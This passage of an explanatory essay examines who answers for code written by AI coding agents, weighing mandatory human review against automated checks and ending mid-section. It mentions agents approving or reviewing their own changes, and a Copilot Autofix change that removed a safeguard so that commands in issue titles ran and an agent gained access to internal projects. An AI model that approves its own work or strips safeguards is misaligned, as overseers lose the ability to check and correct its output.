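# Accountability for code written by AI agents, and whether it speeds up or slows down software engineering

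## How software teams decide who answers for a change

Accountability for code is the duty of a person or team to explain and justify a change to a program to others who can question it and impose consequences. Software teams decide who has that duty through a few routines. Colleagues read each other's changes, someone with authority approves them, each part of the program has a named owner, and the team meets after a serious failure to work out what happened. These routines developed when people wrote the code, but coding agents now write a good deal of it. These agents are AI systems that edit files, run tests and propose changes over many steps without a person dictating each one. Some engineers think the routines help teams deliver faster by letting them hand work to agents with confidence, while others think the routines limit delivery to the speed at which people can read the changes.

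The central routine is code review, the roughly fifty-year-old practice of reading a colleague's code before accepting it. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the formal, in-person "code inspections" of the 1970s, through the pair programming of the 1990s and 2000s (two developers working together on the same code), to today's written comments in a web tool. In the paper's survey of 100 developers at five companies, conducted between December 2024 and November 2025, the median respondent spent about three hours a week on review. Besides finding mistakes, review has always served to spread responsibility across a team, since a colleague who has read and accepted a change is partly answerable for it.

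### The path of a change

Suppose an online shop wants to stop automated buyers from flooding its order page, and a product manager files a ticket asking for a limit on how many orders one customer can place in a minute. The product manager answers for whether the change is worth making. The ticket and any discussion under it stay on file.

A developer picks up the ticket and writes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone. She answers for whether the code does what the ticket asked. She saves her work in commits, and Git, the tool most teams use to track changes to their code, stores an author's name, a time and a short message with each one. Months later, anyone can run git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file and the name on that commit. Engineers mostly use it to find out whom to ask about the code, rather than to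 assign blame. It sometimes misleads even when people write all the code, because a developer who only re-indents a file will appear as the last person to change every line in it.

When the code is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to be checked before it joins the main version. Tests, type checks and security scans then run automatically, a process engineers call continuous integration (CI). CI logs each pass and failure. Nobody answers for a single run, but whoever maintains the tests answers for whether a pass is meaningful.

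Another developer then reviews the change, comments on it, and either asks for corrections or approves it. Two rules commonly determine who the reviewer can be. The first uses a code owners file, which assigns parts of the program to people or teams. A change to the payment code, for example, needs approval from the payments team, which will also have to maintain that code after the author moves on to other work. The second, separation of duties, is also used in accounting and bars the person who makes a change from being the only one to approve it. It guards against both dishonest and careless insiders. The hosting platform can enforce both rules by preventing the change from being merged, or added to the main version, until the required people have approved it.

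An approval consists of a name, a time and a verdict. Farrag and Saber (2026) write in *Where Accountability Lives* that an approval shows that someone with authority performed an action that the platform stores as approval, but "does not record what that party understood". The reviewer is accountable for having reviewed the change, but no one can tell from the approval how carefully they did it.

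After the merge, someone releases the change to customers, and the engineers on call answer for watching it and reversing it if it causes problems. A deployment log records what was released and when. Suppose the new limit counts everyone in one office building as a single customer and turns away real orders. The engineer on call reverses the change within the hour, and a few days later the team holds an incident review.

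Many teams make these reviews "blameless". Participants assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew at the time, and they look for the conditions that let the mistake through, such as the lack of any test with customers on a shared network. The author and the reviewer still have to explain what they saw and why they decided as they did, but the team does not punish them for an honest mistake. The review produces a written report, which usually lists repairs and names the person responsible for each.

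### Accountability and liability

Farrag and Saber take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. It has five parts: an actor, a forum, the actor's obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum's right to question and judge it, and consequences. In the example, the developer is the actor. The reviewer is her first forum, and the incident review is a later one. She explains herself in the pull request's description and in her replies to comments. The consequences range from a rejected or reversed change to a manager trusting her with less responsibility.

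The definition is useful here mostly because it shows that naming someone in a file does not make them accountable. Git blame identifies an actor, but there is no accountability if nobody ever asks that actor anything or the actor has no answer to give. Software tools are also much better at recording actors than at recording forums. Farrag and Saber read 121 archived documents covering four coding agents, the platform controls around them and the policies of seven providers, and had to leave the forum out because it does not appear in that material.

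Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or repair it, is separate from the duty to explain a change. If merchants who sell through the shop lose a day's orders and claim compensation, they will normally claim against the company, even though the developer is the one who must explain what happened. Buying a coding agent from another company can separate the two duties further, because the provider's terms generally leave the user responsible for whether the output is correct. A team can therefore know who is liable for a piece of code and still have nobody who can explain it.

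### What changes when an agent writes the code

Farrag and Saber open with a case in which a coding agent works on a ticket. Working on its own branch, the agent makes the change, signs the commits with its own name and submits a pull request. A developer looks the change over, approves it and merges it, and it later fails in production. Every step of the old process took place and left its usual record, but some of those records now lead to nobody, or to the wrong person.

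Of the ways teams decide who answers for a change, authorship is the one AI agents weaken most. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, argue that the controls around a commit "were built for a person who stayed with the change". Reviewers, owners and auditors could go back to that person with questions, but once an agent's session ends, there is no colleague to ask. The git log shows what changed, but not which model made the change, which tools it called, or what instructions it was following. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing software releases, and they are proposing a new kind of record to fill this gap, so they have some interest in the gap being large. They slightly overstate it at the start by describing the agent's reasoning as vanishing when the session ends, though they later acknowledge that the software running an agent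 typically keeps a transcript. Teams lack a dependable link between that transcript and the resulting commit.

Human authors also become unavailable, since they change jobs and forget why they did things. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because a human author is usually around for the weeks in which most questions come up. Asking a fresh agent session to explain the code is a poor substitute. It can read the code and offer a plausible reason for it, but that may not be the earlier session's reason. Rerunning the request and watching may not settle the question either, since, as Kainan and Hershman point out, the same request may take a different path the next time.

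The commit history often doesn't name the agent that wrote a change. A developer who runs an agent on her own machine may commit the result under her own name, and git blame will then show her name beside code she only accepted. Some tools add a line to the commit message that credits the agent as co-author, which helps but doesn't show how closely she read the code. If a colleague asks her about the code a year later, she may know no more about it than the colleague does.

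Agents can also weaken separation of duties in a way that is easy to miss. If a developer instructs an agent, the agent opens a pull request from its own account, and the same developer approves it, the change appears to follow the rule because the platform records two identities, even though only one person was involved. A team that notices this gap can close it by treating whoever gave the instruction as an author.

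Approval may no longer involve a person. Of the four tools in Farrag and Saber's study, two require a person to act when a change is merged, one only recommends it, and the fourth, Cursor, documents an agent that can approve changes below a risk threshold someone set in advance. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating whatever the product suggests. Agents commonly review agents' code as well. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and could benefit from a finding that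 review is in disarray. Even so, the 14% figure suggests that most teams have not thought through who answers for what.

Even the ticket that starts a change now matters less. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that product managers used to filter requests because engineering time was expensive, and that now that code is cheap, "review is the only gate left". That is a vendor's view, and it leaves out the automated checks, which run on an agent's code just as they do on a person's. Those checks have a new weakness, though, because an agent that writes both the code and the tests may base both on the same misreading of the ticket.

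Farrag and Saber warn that this can lead to what Romanchuk and Bondar call a "responsibility vacuum", in which a decision has clearly been made but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. A developer who approves forty agent changes in an afternoon has the authority, but the agent, if anything does, has the grasp of the details. Romanchuk and Bondar argue from how organisations work and offer no data, so they describe a possibility without showing how often it occurs. Farrag and Saber don't blame agents for all of it, since approvals recorded very little about the approver's understanding long before agents existed.

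### How much code AI now writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stated on April 22, 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The person on record for this AI-generated code approved it or instructed the AI to write it, rather than typing it.

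Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Neither company is typical, and nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The closest figure comes from a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites the survey alongside Pichai's number. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that, on average, AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, though "significantly assisted" can mean many things.

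A more recent source, GitHub's yearly *Octoverse* report (2026), describes record activity on the code-hosting site as developers build with agents. According to GitHub data relayed in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), more than 40% of the site's pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests in one month, roughly six times the March count. A pull request begun by an agent may not be merged, so these figures measure what reaches reviewers rather than customers. They may be more relevant to the question of who has to read and approve changes.

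The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster engineers are working. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, nobody knows how to convert that share into a speed-up. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

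### Measuring delivery, and where engineers part ways

Software teams have better measures than lines of code. Lead time is how long a change takes to get from commit to customers, including any wait for a reviewer. Throughput is how many changes the team releases in a given period. Change failure rate is the share of released changes that cause a fault and have to be repaired or reversed. Time to restore is how long the team takes to get the service working again after such a fault.

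The speed measures mean little without the failure measures. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a week, of which 5% fail. It adopts agents, stops waiting for reviewers, and now releases 200 changes a week, of which 10% fail. Its working changes have risen from 95 to 180 a week, but its failures have risen from 5 to 20. If "faster" means more working software without more failures, this team has not become faster, although a dashboard showing only lead time and throughput would suggest it had. Incident reports would likewise miss the problem at a team whose reviewers keep failures at 5 a week but let through only 60 changes.

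Some engineers want to keep a named person answerable for every change because they believe a team can safely delegate to agents only if somebody understands each change well enough to explain it later. Others would drop mandatory human approval because they believe automated checks, agent review and quick reversal can protect customers at a pace no human reader could match. A third group would make people answer for systems instead of single changes. The payments team, for example, would answer for how payments behave in production and for the limits it sets on its agents, whether or not anyone had read a particular line.

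## The case for keeping a named person answerable for every change

Many of the engineers who want a named person behind every change use coding agents heavily themselves. Addy Osmani makes the fullest case for this position in *Own the Outer Loop* (2026), the written version of a keynote he gave at a conference for AI engineers. He describes an inner loop in which agents investigate a task, write code, check it and repeat. Engineers own an outer loop, in which they set the agents' limits, review the evidence the agents return, decide whether to ship, and answer for that decision later. Osmani calls the decision the "verdict" and wants it to stay with the person who owns the work, even when a model wrote every line.

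GitHub had already taken the same position. In *Code review in the age of AI* (2025), the company says the person accountable for code that a model partly wrote is "the developer who hits 'Merge.'" GitHub also sells Copilot, an AI coding tool, so it has an interest in making customers answerable for what the tool writes.

### Why it has to be a person

One argument for keeping a named person answerable is that someone can explain a failure and learn from it. When the online shop's order limit turned away customers who shared an office, the team wanted to know why. The developer who submitted the change can tell them, or admit that she never thought about the case. She will probably remember the episode the next time she writes a limit, and her colleagues may check her work more closely for a while. The agent's session has ended by then. Osmani writes that agents can choose and merge within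 a policy but "cannot inherit the consequences".

The point about learning is weaker than it looks. Peter Steinberger, a developer who often runs between three and eight agents at once, has his agent add a note to its standing instructions whenever something happens that it should remember, and by 2025 the file had reached about 800 lines. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) quotes him comparing it to "organizational scar tissue". An agent that reads that file has, in a practical sense, learned from its failures. The point about consequences is harder to rebut. A team can restrict an agent after a failure, but customers and managers who want an explanation still need a person to give it.

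A known owner also helps people who never read the change. The shop's on-call engineer can release the new limit without studying it, because she knows a colleague has checked it and will respond if it fails. Without that colleague, she would have to check the code herself, and so would everyone else whose work depends on it. Osmani writes that accountability "turns leverage into trust". He adds that an organisation is unlikely to ask for agents' work if nobody can explain what changed and why it was safe.

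Supporters think clear ownership lets a team delegate more and saves time because people don't redo each other's checks. Neither Osmani nor GitHub measures the time saved, and teams have to weigh it against the time spent waiting for an approver.

### What developers keep for themselves

Ververs and colleagues studied what four early adopters, including Steinberger, wrote about their work with agents in 2025. They chose engineers who had built a reputation before coding agents existed and who declared no ties to companies that sell such agents. All four hold themselves responsible for the result, but they mean different things by that.

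Armin Ronacher reviews every line and insists that "AI doesn't own the code". He once asked an agent for a rate limiter, like the shop's order limit. It worked, but it stored its data badly and lacked jitter, the small random variation in timing that keeps blocked programs from all retrying at once. Ronacher thought these flaws were easy to fix for someone who knows rate limiters, but dangerous otherwise. Mitchell Hashimoto removes an agent's bug fix if he can't follow it, saying "I'm not shipping code I don't understand." Simon Willison thinks a developer's job is to deliver code with proof that it works.

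Steinberger admits, "most code I don't read", and relies on knowing what the components are and how they fit together. Ververs and colleagues count this as system-level ownership, which is generous if the aim is to have someone who can explain each change. Osmani is closer to Steinberger than his language suggests. He accepts that an agent can ship more than its owner can review, and he wants engineers to decide how much of the output to sample.

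In August and September 2026 Ververs and colleagues put the question to a wider group. Of the 242 developers whose answers they kept, 171 used coding agents at least monthly. Those users divided the work like this:

| Task | Mainly or only the human | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
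| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into chunks a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Writing the code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |

These developers still make the final judgment, but they have handed off much of the reading it depends on. Almost all respondents also agreed that a developer who uses an agent is just as accountable for a defect as if she had written the code herself. Ververs and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the sample is only loosely representative. Agreeing with a survey statement about accountability also doesn't commit a respondent to anything.

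Dorner and colleagues found similar expectations among the 100 developers they surveyed at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank. 47% expected to spend more time on code review over the next five years, 30% about the same and 23% less. The questionnaire didn't focus on AI, but many people brought it up in their written answers. One expected human involvement to become "much more important", and others wanted a person to review AI-written code so the company could avoid lawsuits. Some doubted an AI would catch mistakes in code it had generated.

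Dorner and colleagues grouped these answers into themes without counting them, so we can't tell how many of the 100 respondents held each view. They collected the last answers in November 2025, the month when, according to Ververs and colleagues, a new Claude model made agents reliable enough for much wider use. The survey is therefore good evidence of what developers wanted before that change, but a poor guide to how much oversight today's agents need.

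### The Linux kernel's rule

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone, have made this position a written rule. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule goes back to a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept. They agreed that human accountability for these changes was not negotiable. The rule came out with Linux 7.0.

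The *AI Coding Assistants* page of the Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by tag, the line in which a contributor certifies under their own name that they have the right to submit the code. Only a human can legally make that certification. The human submitter must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. A companion page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the submission without a detailed review.

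Until the autumn of 2026, Linux kernel contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" tag to patches that an AI had helped write, and the kernel documentation still contained that requirement in September. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had defended the tag on the kernel mailing list in July as "useful already for many patches in my subsystems". In October Sasha Levin, who had originally pushed for a written rule, proposed dropping the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) attributes the proposal to poor compliance. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others ignored it on purpose.

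Kroah-Hartman changed his mind and backed removing the tag. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, joked that the project might as well ban compilers and make people write assembly code to prove they understand their programs. He cares whether developers understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. By early November the tag was gone from the documentation, but submitters' responsibilities had not changed.

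Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but contributors can now put that in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and leave it out of the permanent history. In LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blogger who dislikes the change complains that nobody will readily be able to tell whether an AI introduced a bad defect. That makes it harder to study the faults AI makes, but it matters less for deciding who has to explain a patch, because the submitter has to do that either way.

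The tag's failure also raises doubt about the rest of the rule, because someone who skips a one-line disclosure may also sign off on code without reading it. Maintainers can find out by asking the submitter to explain the patch, but they have the least time to spare.

### Who has to prove that a change works

One Linux kernel reviewer has already given up memory management duties, complaining that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. An agent makes it easy to produce a change that looks finished. If the submitter hasn't checked that it works, the reviewer has to, so a careless submitter can create hours of work for other people in a few minutes. Supporters of named ownership therefore want the submitter to show that the change works.

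Willison describes junior engineers who hand their colleagues enormous, untested pull requests and expect the reviewer to do the rest, which he calls "a dereliction of duty". He wants submitters to prove in two ways that a change works. They should run it and see that it behaves correctly, preferably pasting the commands and their output into the pull request. They should also include an automated test that passes with the change and fails without it.

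To check the shop's order limit, the developer might place a burst of orders from one account and show that the site starts refusing them. She could then place the same number from several accounts in one office and show that they all go through. The second demonstration would have exposed the fault before it affected any customers. The automated test would have to fail if someone removed the limit, because otherwise a pass wouldn't show that the limit works.

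Kernel developers ask for much the same when someone uses an AI assistant to find bugs. For anything that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and drop the report if the bug isn't real. It must then write a fix, build it, confirm that it works, and state plainly what it could not test. It may never send anything to the maintainers itself, so a person reviews the result and submits it.

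A little evidence suggests that this kind of preparation saves reviewers' time. GitHub reports, based on interviews, that developers who ran Copilot's review on their own changes before opening a pull request cut the later back-and-forth by roughly a third. GitHub sells the tool and doesn't state how many developers it interviewed, so the number deserves little weight. Some reduction is believable, because developers can fix problems like missing tests and untidy imports before the reviewer sees them.

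### Blame without control

*The Responsibility Gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) raises a harder problem for this position. It argues that people normally hold a machine's operator responsible only if the operator could predict and control what the machine did. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee, so blaming either seems unfair, and there is nobody else to blame.

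A developer who instructs a coding agent is partly in that position, since she can't predict what it will write. But she can read and run the code before it affects anyone, and she controls whether to submit it, so she is fairly answerable for it as long as she has time to review it. If she has forty changes to review in an afternoon, she doesn't have enough time and can't fairly be held answerable, which is the gap Matthias described.

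The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the blame. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in those conditions, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared.

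The software equivalent would be a developer whose manager gives her six agents, counts how many changes she merges each week, and puts her name on all of them. She only has time to glance at each change. When one fails, the incident reviewers find her name and approval on it, and the company can conclude that the process was sound and she was careless. Named ownership makes this easier because every change has someone's name on it.

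Most agent users in Ververs and colleagues' survey agreed both that the developer should be fully accountable and that the AI tool may have caused the defect. This seems reasonable if accountability means explaining what happened and helping to repair it, but it is unfair if developers are punished for defects they had no realistic chance of catching. A blameless incident review gives them some protection, provided that the manager who set the pace of work also has to explain that decision.

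Even a conscientious owner may not understand the code well enough to answer for it. Osmani cites a Wharton study in which nearly three-quarters of people accepted an AI's answer when it was wrong, and felt more confident than they would have without it. He also cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who worked through AI scored 50% on a quiz about the code, against 67% for those who didn't. Osmani uses these results to argue that engineers must take ownership, but the results suggest just as strongly that some owners would struggle to explain their own changes.

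### The price in speed

Supporters answer that developers should submit only what they can explain and limit their work in progress. Developers who follow both rules never put their names to changes they had no chance to understand. Ronacher and Hashimoto keep each piece of work small enough to review. Willison says he can review and land only one significant change at a time, and he uses his other agents for research and small repairs that need little thought.

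Suppose a developer needs half an hour to understand an ordinary change well enough to defend it, and can do this for four hours a day. She can then submit at most eight changes a day, whether she runs two agents or twenty. Osmani describes a related problem, the "orchestration tax", in which starting more agents is easy but the person in charge of them has no more attention to give. Once the developer reaches eight changes, a faster agent won't help her submit more. She can ask for simpler changes and better evidence, or the team can hire another person.

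The supporters already relax the rule where little is at stake. Hashimoto kept some simulation code that he called "honestly pretty gross", because it worked and wasn't part of the program he released. The strict rule is easiest to justify in a project like the kernel, where a fault can reach a huge number of machines and maintainers already have too little time to read patches. Half an hour of careful reading for every change is much harder to justify at the online shop, where the engineer on call can reverse a bad change within the hour.

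## The case that mandatory human approval holds back innovation

The online shop can reverse a bad change within the hour, so its engineers may wonder why every change has to wait for a person's approval. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that most changes shouldn't. He thinks that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, and that human approval of their code gives false assurance, can't keep up with the agents, and costs more than it is worth. He relies on earlier research and reports no new experiment, so his conclusion is only as strong as that research.

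Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. He thinks agents could approve the rest, including small features, bug fixes and updates to outside libraries.

Mandatory approval can limit how many ideas a team tries. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, offers the title of *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026) as a rule of thumb and admits that no theory supports it. Pennarun describes a bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write and another five hours to get through review, almost all of it waiting. If an agent writes the fix in three minutes, the total falls from five and a half hours to just over five. A team that wants to show customers ten versions of a feature similarly gains little from writing code faster if each version has to wait for a reviewer.

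### Can agents do a reviewer's job?

Monperrus takes his list of the purposes of code review from a 2013 study of Microsoft developers: finding defects, enforcing a common style, spreading knowledge, and keeping everyone aware of what is changing. He points out that a human reviewer usually sees only the changed lines, while an agent can also consult the rest of the file, its history and all the tests. An agent can fix what it finds and rerun the tests at any hour. It can also explain each change to the team in writing, though Monperrus accepts that colleagues may talk less and suggests mentoring and pair programming to compensate. He makes no separate argument about awareness, and although an agent can summarise every change, somebody still has to read the summaries.

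His evidence on defects is too weak to support his conclusion. He cites SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults from open-source projects, where the best score rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. Repairing a reported fault is a different task from noticing an unreported one. His main studies of automated review date from 2022 and 2023, so they probably understate what today's agents can do, but they can't show that agents now catch everything a person would.

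He also calls agent reviews "deterministic", but the same language model may approve a change on one run and reject it on the next.

### Approval without scrutiny

Monperrus is more persuasive about what happens when people must approve everything. He expects reviewers to approve agents' code without checking it properly, because the code tends to look tidy and pass its tests, and a proper check takes a lot of effort. The paper he cites for this is from 2015, long before coding agents, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that even a reviewer who means to be careful may skim, because thorough checking takes far more effort than a click and the harm from a missed defect feels remote.

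*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes a June 2026 change, co-authored by GitHub's Copilot Autofix, that removed a safeguard from a public project of the data company Snowflake. Anyone could then type commands into the title of a bug report and have Snowflake's automation run them. Five days later, an agent run by the security firm Wiz found the flaw and used it to get read access to internal engineering and security projects. Wiz couldn't tell whether Autofix had introduced the flaw or only failed to notice it.

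Goldsmith assumes that a person approved the change, as a company of that size would normally require, but he does not describe the review. He argues that a short script could have blocked any change that removed such a safeguard, regardless of how the change was described. His company sets up agents for clients, and he recommends such controls to them.

The false assurance that token review gives is a reason to end it, but a team could also review fewer changes and read them properly. Monperrus's exceptions amount to that. Osmani's *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) describes much the same approach, choosing where to rely on automated constraints instead of reading the code.

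### What takes the reader's place

Few opponents of mandatory approval would simply remove it. Ankit Jain, in *How to Kill the Code Review*, proposes five layers of checking, each of which will miss some faults that another may catch. For the shop's order limit, they might work like this:

1. Three agents write the limit separately, and the team keeps the version that passes the most checks or changes the least code.
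2. Automated checks test it against fixed rules, such as a ban on passwords in the code.
3. People decide what counts as success before any agent starts work, for example that the eleventh order in a minute fails and the tenth goes through.
4. The agent can edit only the files it needs. If it touches the login system, changes the structure of the database or adds an outside library, the change goes to a person.
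5. Another agent checks the result without telling the first what it will look for, and a third tries to break it.

Jain runs Aviator, which sells tools to engineering teams that are adopting AI, so he benefits if teams rebuild their process this way. His rule is that people must not review code, but the fourth layer sends some code to people for review, so his actual proposal is close to Monperrus's.

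Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing readable programs, said in July 2026 that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents" (quoted in Seemann, 2026, *Releasing AI-generated software*). He said this was the only way to benefit from their productivity. Instead, he relied on a long list of tests and quality measures. One was mutation testing, in which a program introduces small errors into the code to see whether the tests detect them.

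Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Robert Martin comparing not reading an agent's code to not reading the machine code that a compiler produces. The comparison overstates how reliable agents are, because a compiler translates an exact program by fixed rules, while an agent has to guess whatever the request left out.

Martin's checks took a lot of time. According to Goldsmith, in August he estimated his overall gain at about fivefold, although he saw agents finish small tasks ten to twenty times faster than he could. He still read the agents' audits of their own work closely, especially the parts about what they had not done. Goldsmith describes Martin's work as a retired consultant's side project, so we can infer little from it about a company with millions of customers.

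By September, Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments*, Martin was saying that agents had improved so much that he no longer needed his harness, the elaborate set of constraints he had built around them, or perhaps needed only a very light one. This was a partial retreat from his earlier approach, but not a move towards reading code. Fowler complains that Martin's posts gave little detail, which makes it hard to judge how well either approach worked.

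Naresh Jain's experiment, published as *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), makes the change of mind plausible for small jobs. Agents built the same web service ten times with a harness and ten times without, and a separate evaluator ran 178 tests that the harness had never used. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) gives the results. The frontier model GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all twenty runs, and the harness raised the cost of an attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68. A cheaper model succeeded in three of ten runs without the harness and in all ten with it. A team with a strong model may therefore be able to drop the harness, but only the evaluator's independent tests showed that the code worked.

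OpenAI has tried developing software with few blocking approvals on a larger scale. Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering* how a team of three engineers, later seven, had the company's coding agent, Codex, write every line of a new product. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase grew to around a million lines. People could review a pull request but didn't have to. Codex ran a separate copy of the product for each change, operated it as a user would, and read its logs. Other agents reviewed the changes, and Codex often merged them itself.

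Lopopolo estimates that building the product with Codex took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have. Nobody built the product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Codex. Lopopolo also doesn't report a change failure rate. The account shows that a team can build a working product this way, but not that the team can deliver more without more failures.

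At first, the engineers also had to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down their standards as rules and had agents do most of the cleaning. Lopopolo warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools, and doesn't know how well the design will hold up over several years.

The team's reason for letting changes through was that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo thinks the same policy would be irresponsible at a team that produces changes slowly. But the pace of work mostly determines how much waiting slows a team down. Whether a fault can safely be corrected later depends on how much damage it does before someone notices it, and this product's users were OpenAI employees and a group of outside testers.

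### Why a company may check more than it needs to

Opponents of mandatory approval can also explain why companies might keep it even when it costs too much. Suppose a shop's security manager must approve any new feature that handles customer data. If she approves one that leaks data, everyone will know she approved it. If she delays a good feature for a month, the shop may lose more money, but nobody will investigate the lost sales. So it is safer for her to ask for another check, even when the shop would be better off without it.

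Stay SaaSy's *Stop Blocking Things at the Last Minute* describes people in software companies who can block a release but aren't responsible for whether other teams get anything done. It suggests judging these people partly on how much those teams deliver within their requirements. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long made a similar complaint about American drug regulators. Approving a harmful drug can damage an official's career, while delaying a useful one rarely makes the news.

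Some evidence suggests that managers protect themselves in this way. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) reports a survey of 950 managers in a public administration. On average, they said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year were defensive, meaning that they knowingly passed over the best option for the organisation to protect themselves. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) links the habit to a poor attitude to errors and a lack of open communication.

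A later experiment, *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), gave scenarios to 315 managers at a large organisation. The managers made more defensive decisions when people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and leaders were not open with them. A first estimate put the lost opportunities at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue. The results suggest that blameless incident reviews could make approvers less cautious, although neither study covered code review and a defensive decision isn't always a demand for more checking.

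Other people in the same company have the opposite incentive. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), product managers said that promotions depended on shipping products. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that teams tend to remove too many safeguards because they notice a safeguard's drawbacks immediately, while the harm it prevents would come later and be hard to trace to a cause.

In the same company, a security manager can require an approval to protect herself, while the developer who has to give it skims the code to protect his deadline. The company then has too many approvals and overestimates how carefully its code is checked. This would produce the false assurance Monperrus describes, although none of these studies tested for it in software teams.

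### When a review pays for itself

The shop could instead ask what a review is worth to the business. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewing a change costs $200, including the cost of the delay. Suppose also that 2% of changes are faulty and that review catches a quarter of those. Out of 200 changes, four are faulty and review catches one. The shop has spent 200 × $200, or $40,000, to catch it, so review pays only if an escaped fault costs more than $40,000 on average. The general formula is:

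break-even cost of a fault = cost of a review ÷ (share of changes that are faulty × share of those faults that review catches)

A mistake in a text label on the order page might cost the shop $500 in confused customers and repair work. Reviewing a change to the label costs $200 and saves an average of $2.50. A fault in the payment code that charges thousands of customers twice might cost $300,000 in refunds, support and lost business. Reviewing a change to that code saves $1,500 on average, well above the $200 cost of the review.

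The order limit falls between the two. If it turns away $3,000 of real orders an hour and the on-call engineer reverses it within the hour, the loss is far below the break-even amount. If nobody notices for a day, the loss is $72,000 and review would have been worthwhile. Good monitoring and quick reversal can therefore make some reviews unnecessary.

The break-even cost also moves a long way when the assumptions change:

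| Situation | Cost of a review | Changes that are faulty | Faults review catches | Break-even cost of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $200 | 2% | 25% | $40,000 |
| Weaker automated checks | $200 | 5% | 25% | $16,000 |
| Good evidence makes review quicker | $50 | 2% | 25% | $10,000 |
| Agents have already found most of the faults | $200 | 1% | 10% | $200,000 |

Monperrus thinks most teams are already moving towards the situation in the last row, because better agents leave fewer faults for people to find while a person's time costs as much as ever. Engineers who want submitters to prove that their changes work are aiming for the third row, where human review is cheap enough to keep.

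The formula counts only the faults that review catches. It leaves out what colleagues learn from reading each other's code, and any extra care developers take because someone will read their work. It also leaves out dishonest insiders, whom separation of duties is meant to stop.

### Rare disasters

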